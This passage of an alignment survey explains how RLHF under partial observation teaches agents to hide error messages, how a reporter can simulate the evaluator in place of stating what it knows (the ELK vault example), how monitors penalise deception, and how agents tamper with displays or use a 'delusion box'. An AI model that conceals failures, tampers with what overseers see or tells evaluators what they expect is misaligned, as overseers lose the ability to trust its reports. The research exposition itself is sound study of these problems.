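Hiding is deceptive inflation here, and it isn't overjustification because the underestimation error stays the same. Overjustification would occur if the agent could follow a success with a long proof that the program works. Because the rater has to read it, the proof would lower the true return from 5 to 4, but it would raise the learned return from 2.8 to 4, so training would favour it.

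The main theorem (4.5) gives three conditions under which the policy RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy. The conditions are that a given run always produces the same observation, that the selected policy is not truly optimal, and that the optimal policy used for comparison does not maximise J_obs.

For any policy, J_obs equals J plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher J_obs than the optimal policy but a lower J, so the rater must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) restates this as an inequality in which the selected policy's gain from evaluation error is at least as large as its loss in true value. In the table, the gain is 4.4 and the loss is 0.5.

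The theorem therefore classifies failures and doesn't predict how common they are. If the policy that looks best to raters is also the best policy, the theorem doesn't imply any failure. "Deceptive" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and a policy can meet it without representing the rater or intending anything. They extend the argument to direct preference optimization, a popular variant that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

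### Two installation tasks

Lang and colleagues tested the predictions on two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent installs a graphics driver, which earns a reward of 1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also discard any error messages, in which case a failure subtracts a further r. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks the agent may have hidden a failure or may never have tried.

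If CUDA installs successfully more than a third of the time, the best policy is to attempt it and leave error messages on. The theory predicts that RLHF will instead teach the agent to discard error messages whenever the rater, seeing a log without errors, thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, this threshold is 83 percent, so the agent would learn to discard error messages even if the rater were 80 percent sure that such a log hid a failure. In experiments with a 50 percent success rate and many combinations of r and the rater's probability, the learned policy switched exactly where the theory predicted.

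Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always lead to a better policy. When CUDA rarely installs successfully, the best policy is to stop after the driver, but stopping leaves a silent log, just as a concealed failure does. If the success rate is 10 percent, r = 1 and the rater is 90 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure, the rater values stopping at −4.4, although its true value is 1. An open attempt has an expected value of −2.5, so RLHF leads to the attempt, which mainly serves to show that the agent is hiding nothing. A less suspicious rater would have taught the agent to conceal failures. Lang and colleagues show that whenever the success rate is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the best policy.

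In the second task, the agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so a silent log could mean success or no attempt. A verbose setting proves success but produces output that the rater would prefer not to read. In the cases studied, the best policy is to install NumPy with default settings, but standard RLHF never selects it. An optimistic rater teaches the agent to skip NumPy and still get credit for installing it, while a sceptical rater teaches it to use the verbose setting. The learned policies matched the predicted threshold except in four cases, where the agent was predicted to skip NumPy but used verbose logging.

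These experiments mostly check the algebra. The rater was a formula that gave exact choice probabilities, the reward model was a short list of numbers, one for each state, and the data were 28 pairs of runs repeated many times. The theory lets the reward model give each run any score, but in the experiments a run's score had to be the sum of the rewards for its states, which may explain the four mismatches. The experiments don't show whether the same thing happens with language models and human raters, a question that later experiments with real raters have addressed.

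### When training takes the rater's beliefs into account

Part of the trouble is that standard training assumes the rater saw everything. Suppose the algorithm knows the rater's beliefs exactly. In the clean-log example, it knows that 2.8 is an average of two returns with weights 0.8 and 0.2. But many pairs of returns have that average. Success could be worth 5 and hidden failure −6, or success could be worth 2 and hidden failure 6:

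   0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2.8
   0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8.

A rater with the second set of values would make exactly the same choices as a rater with the first, so more comparisons cannot distinguish them. An algorithm that selected the second set would train a policy to prefer a hidden failure to a success, whereas standard training scored the two equally. Knowing the rater's beliefs can therefore lead to a worse result than standard training if the algorithm selects the wrong values from those that fit the feedback. Lang and colleagues give a case in which standard training finds the right policy but some return functions compatible with the feedback lead to a wrong one.

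Their ambiguity theorem (5.2) describes all the possibilities. A return function fits the choices of a rater with known beliefs if and only if it has the form

   G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation, so that B·G′ = 0, and it must be possible to build it by adding up rewards for individual states. In the clean-log example, G′ lowers success by 3 and raises hidden failure by 12, and 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 12 = 0. The same recipe works with any multiple of these numbers, so the feedback sets no upper limit on how good a hidden failure might be.

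In longer tasks, the second condition can let an algorithm work out the values of outcomes that produce the same log. In the NumPy task, a silent log could mean that the agent stopped after Python or that it succeeded quietly. The states involved in stopping also occur in runs with unambiguous logs, so an algorithm can work out the value of stopping. The value of a quiet success is then the only unknown in the average, and the algorithm can solve for it. Other runs don't help in this way in the CUDA task. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the comparisons determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. Success with error messages off could have any value, and a high value would reward the agent for switching them off.

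Random noise is also easier to correct than a blind spot. Lang and colleagues consider two actions worth −1 and 2, with a rater who mistakes one for the other a third of the time. If the rater thinks both equally likely beforehand, they score the two observations 0 and 1. These scores are different averages of the two unknown values, so together they are enough to recover the true difference of 3, whereas a blind spot would give only one average.

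Lang and colleagues then gave the training method the simulated rater's actual beliefs and compared it with the standard method, using a penalty of r = 1.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard training | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Shows errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | Stops after driver | Stops after driver |
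| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Uses verbose setting | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard training found it in none. But the theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. Both CUDA cases were ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck.

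### How well the beliefs must be known

Nobody has a list of the probabilities that a real rater assigns to every possible run of a complicated system, and raters don't think that way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace runs with *features*, the higher-level properties that people care about, such as whether a program works. A run's return is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the rater values it. The rater scores an observation the same way, using the features they believe are present. This also covers raters who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof that is too hard for them.

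Features can remove ambiguity because the same feature can also appear in observations that the rater understands well. Suppose that in some runs of the clean-log example the agent also demonstrates the program, so the rater is certain it works. If a working program is worth the same with or without a demonstration, feedback on these runs shows that success is worth 5. A hidden failure must then be worth (2.8 − 0.8 × 5) / 0.2 = −6, which is correct, even though the rater has never knowingly seen a hidden failure. Lang and Forré call a model of the rater *complete* when the feedback leaves no ambiguity. This happens, for example, when the rater's beliefs about the available observations vary enough that every possible combination of features is a weighted sum of those beliefs.

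This calculation divides by 0.2, so it magnifies mistakes. Suppose the algorithm uses 80 percent for the rater's confidence in a clean log when the true figure is 90 percent. The rater then scores the log at 3.9, and the algorithm calculates a value of −0.5 for hidden failure. That is much better than the −5 for a visible failure, so training would again teach concealment. The ranking of the two failures already flips when the rater's true confidence is 82 percent.

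Lang and colleagues do prove a robustness theorem (5.4). If there is no ambiguity and the beliefs attributed to the rater are close enough to the rater's actual beliefs, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to the error in the attributed beliefs. But the constant of proportionality grows as the rater's beliefs come closer to leaving an ambiguity, and the example shows that a small error can change a close ranking.

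The algorithm can't simply estimate the rater's beliefs from the same choices. A score of 2.8 for a clean log fits a rater who is 80 percent confident of success and values hidden failure at −6. It also fits one who is 60 percent confident and values hidden failure at −0.5. This is the same problem as Armstrong's tea drinker, with beliefs in place of irrationality.

Raters' beliefs can also change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming changed people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities and, by a statistically significant amount, their preferences. Lang and colleagues instead model beliefs about what the agent did, but the two kinds of belief are probably connected, since a clean log is more reassuring when the agent has a good reputation. A list of beliefs compiled for one group of raters might therefore be wrong for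 the next group, or for the same people after a news story about the product.

To avoid needing the rater's exact beliefs, Lang and Forré propose using a model that *covers* the rater, meaning that it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the rater's true beliefs allow. If such a model is also complete, it can replace the true one. They show that a model covers the rater when a linear map can translate its features into the rater's in a way that agrees with the rater's beliefs about observations. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI system, because researchers have had some success linearly mapping the internal states of language models to features that people can interpret. The proposal is theoretical, and it needs the kind of translation between models of the world that the pointers problem is about.

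Li and colleagues take a different approach because they think beliefs specified by hand won't transfer to open-ended tasks. They add a second AI system, a monitor, which sees the complete record of what the agent did and writes a critique of anything deceptive. A fixed verifier checks the critique against the record, rewards the monitor if the critique is correct, and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for any deception it confirms. They prove that with a perfect verifier, deception disappears at equilibrium if the expected penalty exceeds what a deceptive policy gains from evaluation error. In the clean-log example, a penalty above 8.8 for each hidden failure would be enough. The result also holds with a fallible verifier if its errors are small enough and the penalty allows for them.

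In experiments with language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, Li and colleagues report a 26.0 percent improvement over the best alternative at reducing deception in a role-playing task. Their method uses a system that can examine the complete record, rather than modeling what the rater can't see. It would catch an agent that discards error messages, because the command that discards them is in the record, but it wouldn't help if the record gave no sign of the failure.

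Lang and colleagues also mention letting raters question the policy about what they can't see, which leads to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### How much depends on rational raters

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people aren't Boltzmann-rational. They call the assumption optimistic because they expect the problems with real raters to be at least as bad. This seems right for the negative results. In the clean-log example, standard training teaches concealment as long as raters usually prefer a clean log to an error message, whatever the exact frequency.

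The positive results depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores, not just their order. With β = 1, the rater in the example would prefer the error message to the clean log about 4 times in 10,000. If the same rater also clicked the wrong button once in every hundred comparisons, an algorithm that didn't account for these mistakes would infer a gap of about 4.6 instead of 7.8. The belief-aware experiments avoided this problem by giving the algorithm the exact probabilities. The case that partial observation misleads RLHF is therefore considerably stronger than the case that modelling the rater can correct the problem.

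### Assistants that share the person's goal

In the installation tasks, hiding errors raised the policy's score because training used the rater's estimate. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) asks whether an assistant would still hide information if it shared the person's goal. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what the reward depends on, and the assistant has to learn it.

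One of their examples is close to the CUDA task. Logging is off by default, and installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected value is 0.5. The best assistant reveals its errors because the person acts on that information and the assistant shares in the result.

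Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why an assistant with the right goal might still hide information from a person. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effects on the world and on immediate reward but would give the person more information.

Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and the assistant knows which ones are incompatible with the other software on the machine but can't send a message to say so. The best it can do is leave those versions off the list. This hides information from someone who knows nothing about the assistant's policy, but someone who knows that it removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference if interference is judged by what someone who knows the assistant's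 whole policy can learn. A free and reliable channel for messages also removes the need to interfere, though they point out that real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person prefers. In the paper's example, a person chooses between two computers that both lack graphics processors, and the assistant mislabels one as having them to see which she picks. It uses what it learns when it later has to choose for her. This counts as interference even when the assistant's whole policy is considered. The assistant doesn't need to interfere if the two can communicate freely, or if the person is willing to use her choices to signal her preferences.

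The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a command has two possible settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary shows which setting is better, and the full manual also shows by how much. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the expected result is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because a person who learns that the difference is small chooses the worse setting more often. The summary's advantage depends entirely on the assumed pattern of mistakes, and Emmons and colleagues list tests with human subjects as future work.

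They also simulated a game in which a person chooses among five products, each with one quality that only the person can observe and another that the assistant may be able to observe. The assistant could hide products from the person. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding any product lowered the average result, but hiding became more beneficial the more it knew. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the best strategy was to make the choice for them by hiding every product but one.

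## Why correct training labels do not fix what a model reports

Raters who see only part of a result could ask the system about the rest. In the clean-log example, the rater could ask whether the program really installed, and a truthful answer would supply what the log doesn't show. But it is hard to train a system to answer truthfully about things its trainers can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They argue that a system can learn to give false answers even if every answer it was trained on was correct.

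### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators. An AI system operates the building, and the owner watches through a camera. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the predicted videos instead. A second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video this model rates highest.

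Some sequences keep thieves out, while others let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video looks the same. Extra cameras would make this harder, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't want to rely on them because a complicated enough plan might defeat them all, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to guard against their own security system.

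To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a picture covers the lens, the predictor has to take the picture into account, so its calculations contain information about the tampering even though the video doesn't show it. The proposed way to extract this information is a *reporter*, an added part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how it works.

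People can grade the reporter only on easy cases, because they would often get the answer wrong themselves when tampering is hidden. A weak AI system could operate the vault, so that people can follow everything it does and any tampering is obvious. The trainers would then use only questions they are sure they can answer, and hope that a reporter that answers these correctly will also be truthful about harder ones.

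### Two reporters that fit the same labels

To see how this could fail, suppose the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, models made of variables and arrows like the one Wentworth attributes to a person. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's net has variables such as the diamond's location.

A *direct translator* starts from what the predictor has inferred about the vault. It searches the points in space for the diamond and describes the location in the person's terms, such as "on the pedestal" or "in the thief's bag".

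A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It then works out what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters answer the question about the pedestal as follows:

| What happens | What the video shows | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
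| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind an obviously fake picture | A picture sliding over the lens | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | A diamond | None | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. Both reporters have the lowest possible loss on the first three rows, so more labels of the same sort can't distinguish them. The same was true of the two kinds of reward model for the grasping task. The third row already includes tampering, which shows that examples of tampering aren't enough if people can detect the tampering in all of them.

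Mistaken labels make the problem worse. Suppose the labellers miss a hidden theft in 10 of 10,000 examples. The direct translator's answers match only 9,990 of the labels, while the human simulator's match all 10,000, so training favours the human simulator. Correcting the 10 labels removes this advantage, but both reporters still match the other 9,990. For training to favour the direct translator, the trainers would need correct labels for cases that would fool the person whom the reporter might simulate.

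### Three remedies and how each could fail

Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that works however the predictor works internally. They tested ideas in a game between a "builder", who proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which that training would fail. The situation has to be coherent but doesn't have to be likely, so a counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice.

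One idea is to get labels from someone who knows more than the people watching. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool observers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, and the observers check flaws 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates these observers gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

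But a reporter could instead simulate an ideal observer who checks all hundred flaws. It would match every label the operator writes, and it would still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands, such as an unknown effect in the camera's transistors. Giving the operator AI assistants raises the level of understanding that the reporter has to simulate, but the reporter can still fail beyond that level. (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a recent attempt to get models to extrapolate from weaker evaluators to an ideal one.)

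Another approach keeps the labels and penalises complicated reporters. The direct translator sounds simpler than the human simulator, because it needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's calculations, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world. The breaker replies that the model of human thinking has a fixed size, but the length of the translation rule depends on how the predictor represents the world. A short rule can find the diamond if the predictor represents the vault as solid objects. The rule has to be longer if the predictor works with molecules, and longer again if it works with atoms or fields. Eventually the rule is more complicated than the model of human thinking, and the penalty favours the human simulator.

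Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider a penalty on computing time more hopeful, although it faces a similar objection. The direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to make its own. Whether this saves enough time for the penalty to favor the translator depends on finding training questions that are hard for the simulator.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 awarded in prizes and honourable mentions. One family of proposals starts from two situations with identical videos. The diamond is safe in one, and a thief has taken it in the other. The human simulator must give the same answer for both because its answers depend only on the video, whereas the direct translator gives different answers because the predictor's internal state differs. Training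 could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state.

A reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of randomness. Suppose a person who saw a clean video would think the diamond 90 percent likely to be safe. The reporter could take one digit from the predictor's state and answer "stolen" whenever that digit is 7. It would then answer "stolen" for about a tenth of clean videos, and nobody could predict which ones from the video alone. But the diamond would be no more likely to be missing in those cases than in the others. The reporter would also keep its perfect record in training, because a person would be certain of the answer in the easy cases used there, so the reporter would not answer those at random.

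Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding answers for being useful to a second AI system, for example one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's state from them. Random-looking answers are hard to use this way. A reporter could still encode information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions nobody can check. Restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers makes this harder, but the reporter could still encode information in its answers about facts the video doesn't settle. The Alignment Research Center thought this counterexample required a substantially more pessimistic assumption about the world, and it awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

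When ARC announced the contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it suspected that no scheme based on answers alone would work and that training would also have to depend on the model's structure. At the time, Christiano thought there was about a 50 percent chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case. Researchers have since built datasets based on the vault story, but they have not produced a method that withstands ARC's breaker.

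### The impossibility theorems

The vault argument describes particular reporters and predictors. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent training using *causal influence diagrams*, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for the reward. Arrows show influence, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides.

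In one of their examples, an agent reads weather reports that give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine influences these measurements, so arrows run from sunshine to each of them, and the agent may be able to infer whether the sun was out. But the developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't make the reward depend directly on it, and no arrow can run from sunshine to the reward.

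Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong. A referee who ignores a correct report because he falsely believes his linesmen take bribes is also making an honest call.

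Developers usually can't observe an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. But they can reward correct answers to questions they can check, and an agent that wants this reward does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely. Theorem 4.1 shows that, under certain technical conditions, if an agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to settle a question, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This might suggest that correct feedback is all developers need.

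The difficulty comes with questions outside training. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every situation that training covers. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent that did well in training stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal, and so does very poorly on the original reward. For example, if the developers move the coin, the CoinRun agent that learned to run right may avoid every obstacle but run straight past the coin.

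### The code example

Friedl and colleagues apply this to honesty by adding the evaluator to the diagram. An agent reads pieces of code and predicts whether each is correct. A human engineer also judges the code, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches the engineer's and 0 if not. An agent that always gives the engineer's answer is an *evaluation simulator*. This term is broader than "human simulator" because the evaluator might be a program.

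Theorem 5.1 covers feedback with *learnable* mistakes. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. For example, suppose the agent can recognise race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when two processes happen to run in an unlucky order. The engineer misses 60 percent of them, with no pattern the agent can detect. Calling such code correct then earns an average reward of 0.6, and calling it incorrect earns 0.4, so the best policy is to repeat the engineer's mistake. If the engineer missed only 40 percent, the honest answer would earn more, so random mistakes don't have this effect when the correct verdict is still the most likely one.

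The theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every *robustly capable* agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible reward in every training situation. This follows because agreeing with the evaluator earns more reward than telling the truth wherever the two differ, so an agent that told the truth there would not be robustly capable.

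The proof covers only how such an agent answers in training situations. An agent could call code with race conditions correct, as the engineer usually does, and honestly report every other kind of bug, including kinds the engineer has never seen. It would be dishonest about race conditions without simulating the engineer in general. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer doesn't affect what determines its reward, which excludes an agent that persuades the engineer with its explanation.

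If the training data excludes race conditions and any other code that the engineer would misjudge, all the feedback is correct. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator then both get a reward of 1 every time, so training does not distinguish telling the truth from agreeing with the engineer. When someone later submits code with a race condition, the honest agent reports the bug, but the simulator calls the code correct.

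Theorem 5.2 generalises this case. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. A larger training set doesn't remove this possibility if the evaluator would still be wrong in some situation outside it.

### What the second theorem leaves open

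Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either one. They show that the evaluation simulator earns full reward in training, and it follows almost immediately that such a strategy might produce it. The theorem doesn't give a probability, so it would apply equally to a method that produced the simulator half the time and to one that produced it once in a million runs, provided the developers couldn't rule it out.

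The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem covers only indifferent strategies. Every learning method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to settle on some functions that fit the data rather than others. If developers knew that a method's bias always favoured honest answers, behavioural feedback could be enough.

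The theorem also doesn't cover feedback based on a model's internals. The honest agent and the simulator give the same answers in training, but they may calculate them differently, and feedback that detected the difference could favor the honest agent. Friedl and colleagues recommend work on this, as ARC did four years earlier.

The paper also assumes that the developers and the agent use the same variables and that each question refers clearly to one of them. This sets aside ontology mismatch, the problem that Demski illustrated with depression. The assumption makes the task easier, which makes the negative result more worrying, because an evaluation simulator can pass training even when everyone agrees on what "correct code" means. Without the assumption, it isn't clear how to define an honest answer to a question about something missing from the agent's model.

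Honesty in this sense is also a modest standard, because it requires only the agent's best single guess. If an agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a thief has taken the diamond, its honest answer to "Is the diamond there?" is yes, even though the owner would probably want to know about the 30 percent chance that it is gone.

### Whether learning favours the truth

Optimists reply that training may already have an inductive bias toward accurate reports. A model that has learned to write code probably represents whether a piece of code works. Reporting this may take only a small adjustment, whereas predicting an engineer's verdict requires the same understanding and also knowledge of what the engineer overlooks. Christiano, Cotra and Xu themselves find it plausible, at first sight, that the most natural way for a reporter to answer is to translate the predictor's understanding into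 human language.

This argument is stronger for the vault's predictor than for a language model. A predictor trained only on video would have to learn from scratch how people think to simulate them. A language model is trained on a large amount of human writing, including people's mistakes, and may already represent what a typical person would believe. If so, neither function requires much new learning, and counting the steps doesn't settle which one training will produce.

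Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for evidence by using a small language model in place of the human evaluator. At OpenAI, they first trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, making mistakes as it did so, and they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. A student that only imitated its supervisor would be no more accurate than the supervisor. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

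   (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model.

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40 percent when the supervisor was closer to them in size. Students did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people prefer, which is the job of a reward model. On that task they usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent.

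The students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time and a student agrees with it 80 percent of the time, they must agree on wrong answers at least 10 percent of the time. But larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, although all were trained to match its labels.

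This differs from what Theorem 5.1 predicts because real students aren't robustly capable in the theorem's sense. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student should imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Their students trained briefly on limited data. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. It seems to have learned the task early and the supervisor's errors later. Stopping training when accuracy peaked helped, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

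Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. In a few settings, the student's answers then matched the truth more often than they matched the labels it had trained on. The method relies on the student's confident predictions being about the truth. If a model were equally confident about what its evaluator would say, the same term could strengthen the wrong answer.

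### When the mistakes are easy to learn

Later theoretical work suggests that weak-to-strong generalisation depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises earlier results in which a student improves on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes, and improves more the further its predictions are from the supervisor's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations, which are that the student may have more capacity than the supervisor, training may restrain it more strongly, or training may stop before it has absorbed the errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that a good supervisor is essential and that too much training makes the student overfit the supervisor's labels.

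According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students of different quality. Suppose two engineers each misjudge 10 percent of the code they review, one through random slips and the other by always passing code with race conditions. A student would probably average out the random slips, but it could learn to pass race conditions as a simple rule. A person who can't see part of a result makes the second kind of error, because they give the same label to everything that looks the same to them.

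Burns and colleagues recognised that their experiment might be too easy because small models make odd mistakes that a large model may not readily represent. Future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make human errors much easier to imitate. They also point out that their student models' pretraining data included human writing about many of the tasks, so the knowledge the students were asked to express may have been easier to elicit than superhuman knowledge would be.

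The optimistic argument also depends on truth standing out to the model more than the alternatives do. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that uses no human labels and looks for a set of answers that fit together well according to the model. One test used pairs of poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected a poem's quality with the sun. Truth is a far more useful concept than this one, but the result shows that such methods can only find distinctions that already stand out to the model.

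Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how unsupervised elicitation methods perform when something else stands out more than truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or a different verb tense. None of these features indicated the right answer, but the more salient ones still reduced the methods' accuracy. On a set of political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked which statements were factually correct.

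One of these methods is close to the original plan for the reporter. It trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applies the classifier to harder questions. Although all the labels for the easy statements were correct, this method, like those that use no labels, was unreliable once the harder questions contained a more salient feature. Combining methods of both types helped in some cases, but Canavan and colleagues found no combination that worked reliably.

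## How the object of a goal changes the incentive to deceive or tamper

A reporter only answers questions, but an agent that acts in the world can also change what its evaluator sees. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on what its goal is about. In an invented example, an agent can either work on a task or alter the display that reports the outcome. If it works on the task, the outcome and the display are both good with probability 0.6 and both bad otherwise. If it alters the display, the display looks good with probability 0.95, but the outcome stays bad. The table gives the expected score of each choice under four goals.

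| What the goal is about | Work | Alter the display | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The display (an observation) | 0.6 | 0.95 | Alter |
| The owner's belief, if the owner trusts the display | 0.6 | 0.95 | Alter |
| The agent's own belief, if it remembers what it did | 0.6 | 0 | Work |
| The outcome (the world state) | 0.6 | 0 | Work |

A goal about beliefs can favour either choice, depending on whose beliefs count. An agent that maximises the owner's belief has the same reason to deceive as the assistant that forged a letter from a missing friend. An agent scored on its own belief gains nothing from altering the display as long as it remembers doing so.

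Training may well produce a goal that values both the outcome and the display. If the outcome has weight w and the display has weight 1 − w, working has an expected value of 0.6 and altering has an expected value of 0.95 × (1 − w), so the agent works when w is above about 0.37. This threshold rises as the task gets harder. If working succeeded only 10 percent of the time, the threshold would be almost 0.9.

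### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the case in the first row of this table, using idealised agents with unlimited computing power. They placed a device called the *delusion box* between the world and the agent's inputs. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, and the box runs the program on whatever the world sends back. The first program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs anything.

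Three of the four agents use the box. A reinforcement-learning agent, whose reward arrives as part of its observations, sets the box to report the maximum reward forever. A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a condition on its observations, sets it to produce the shortest sequence that meets the condition. An agent that earns utility by predicting its inputs uses the box to make them monotonous.

Let P be the reinforcement-learning agent's probability that the box exists, r its average reward without using the box, and 1 the maximum reward. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. With an average reward of 0.6, that threshold is about 71 percent.

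The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It has little to learn from the output of a program it wrote itself, so it mostly avoids the box. This doesn't help much with designing useful agents, since people usually want a system to do something other than learn.

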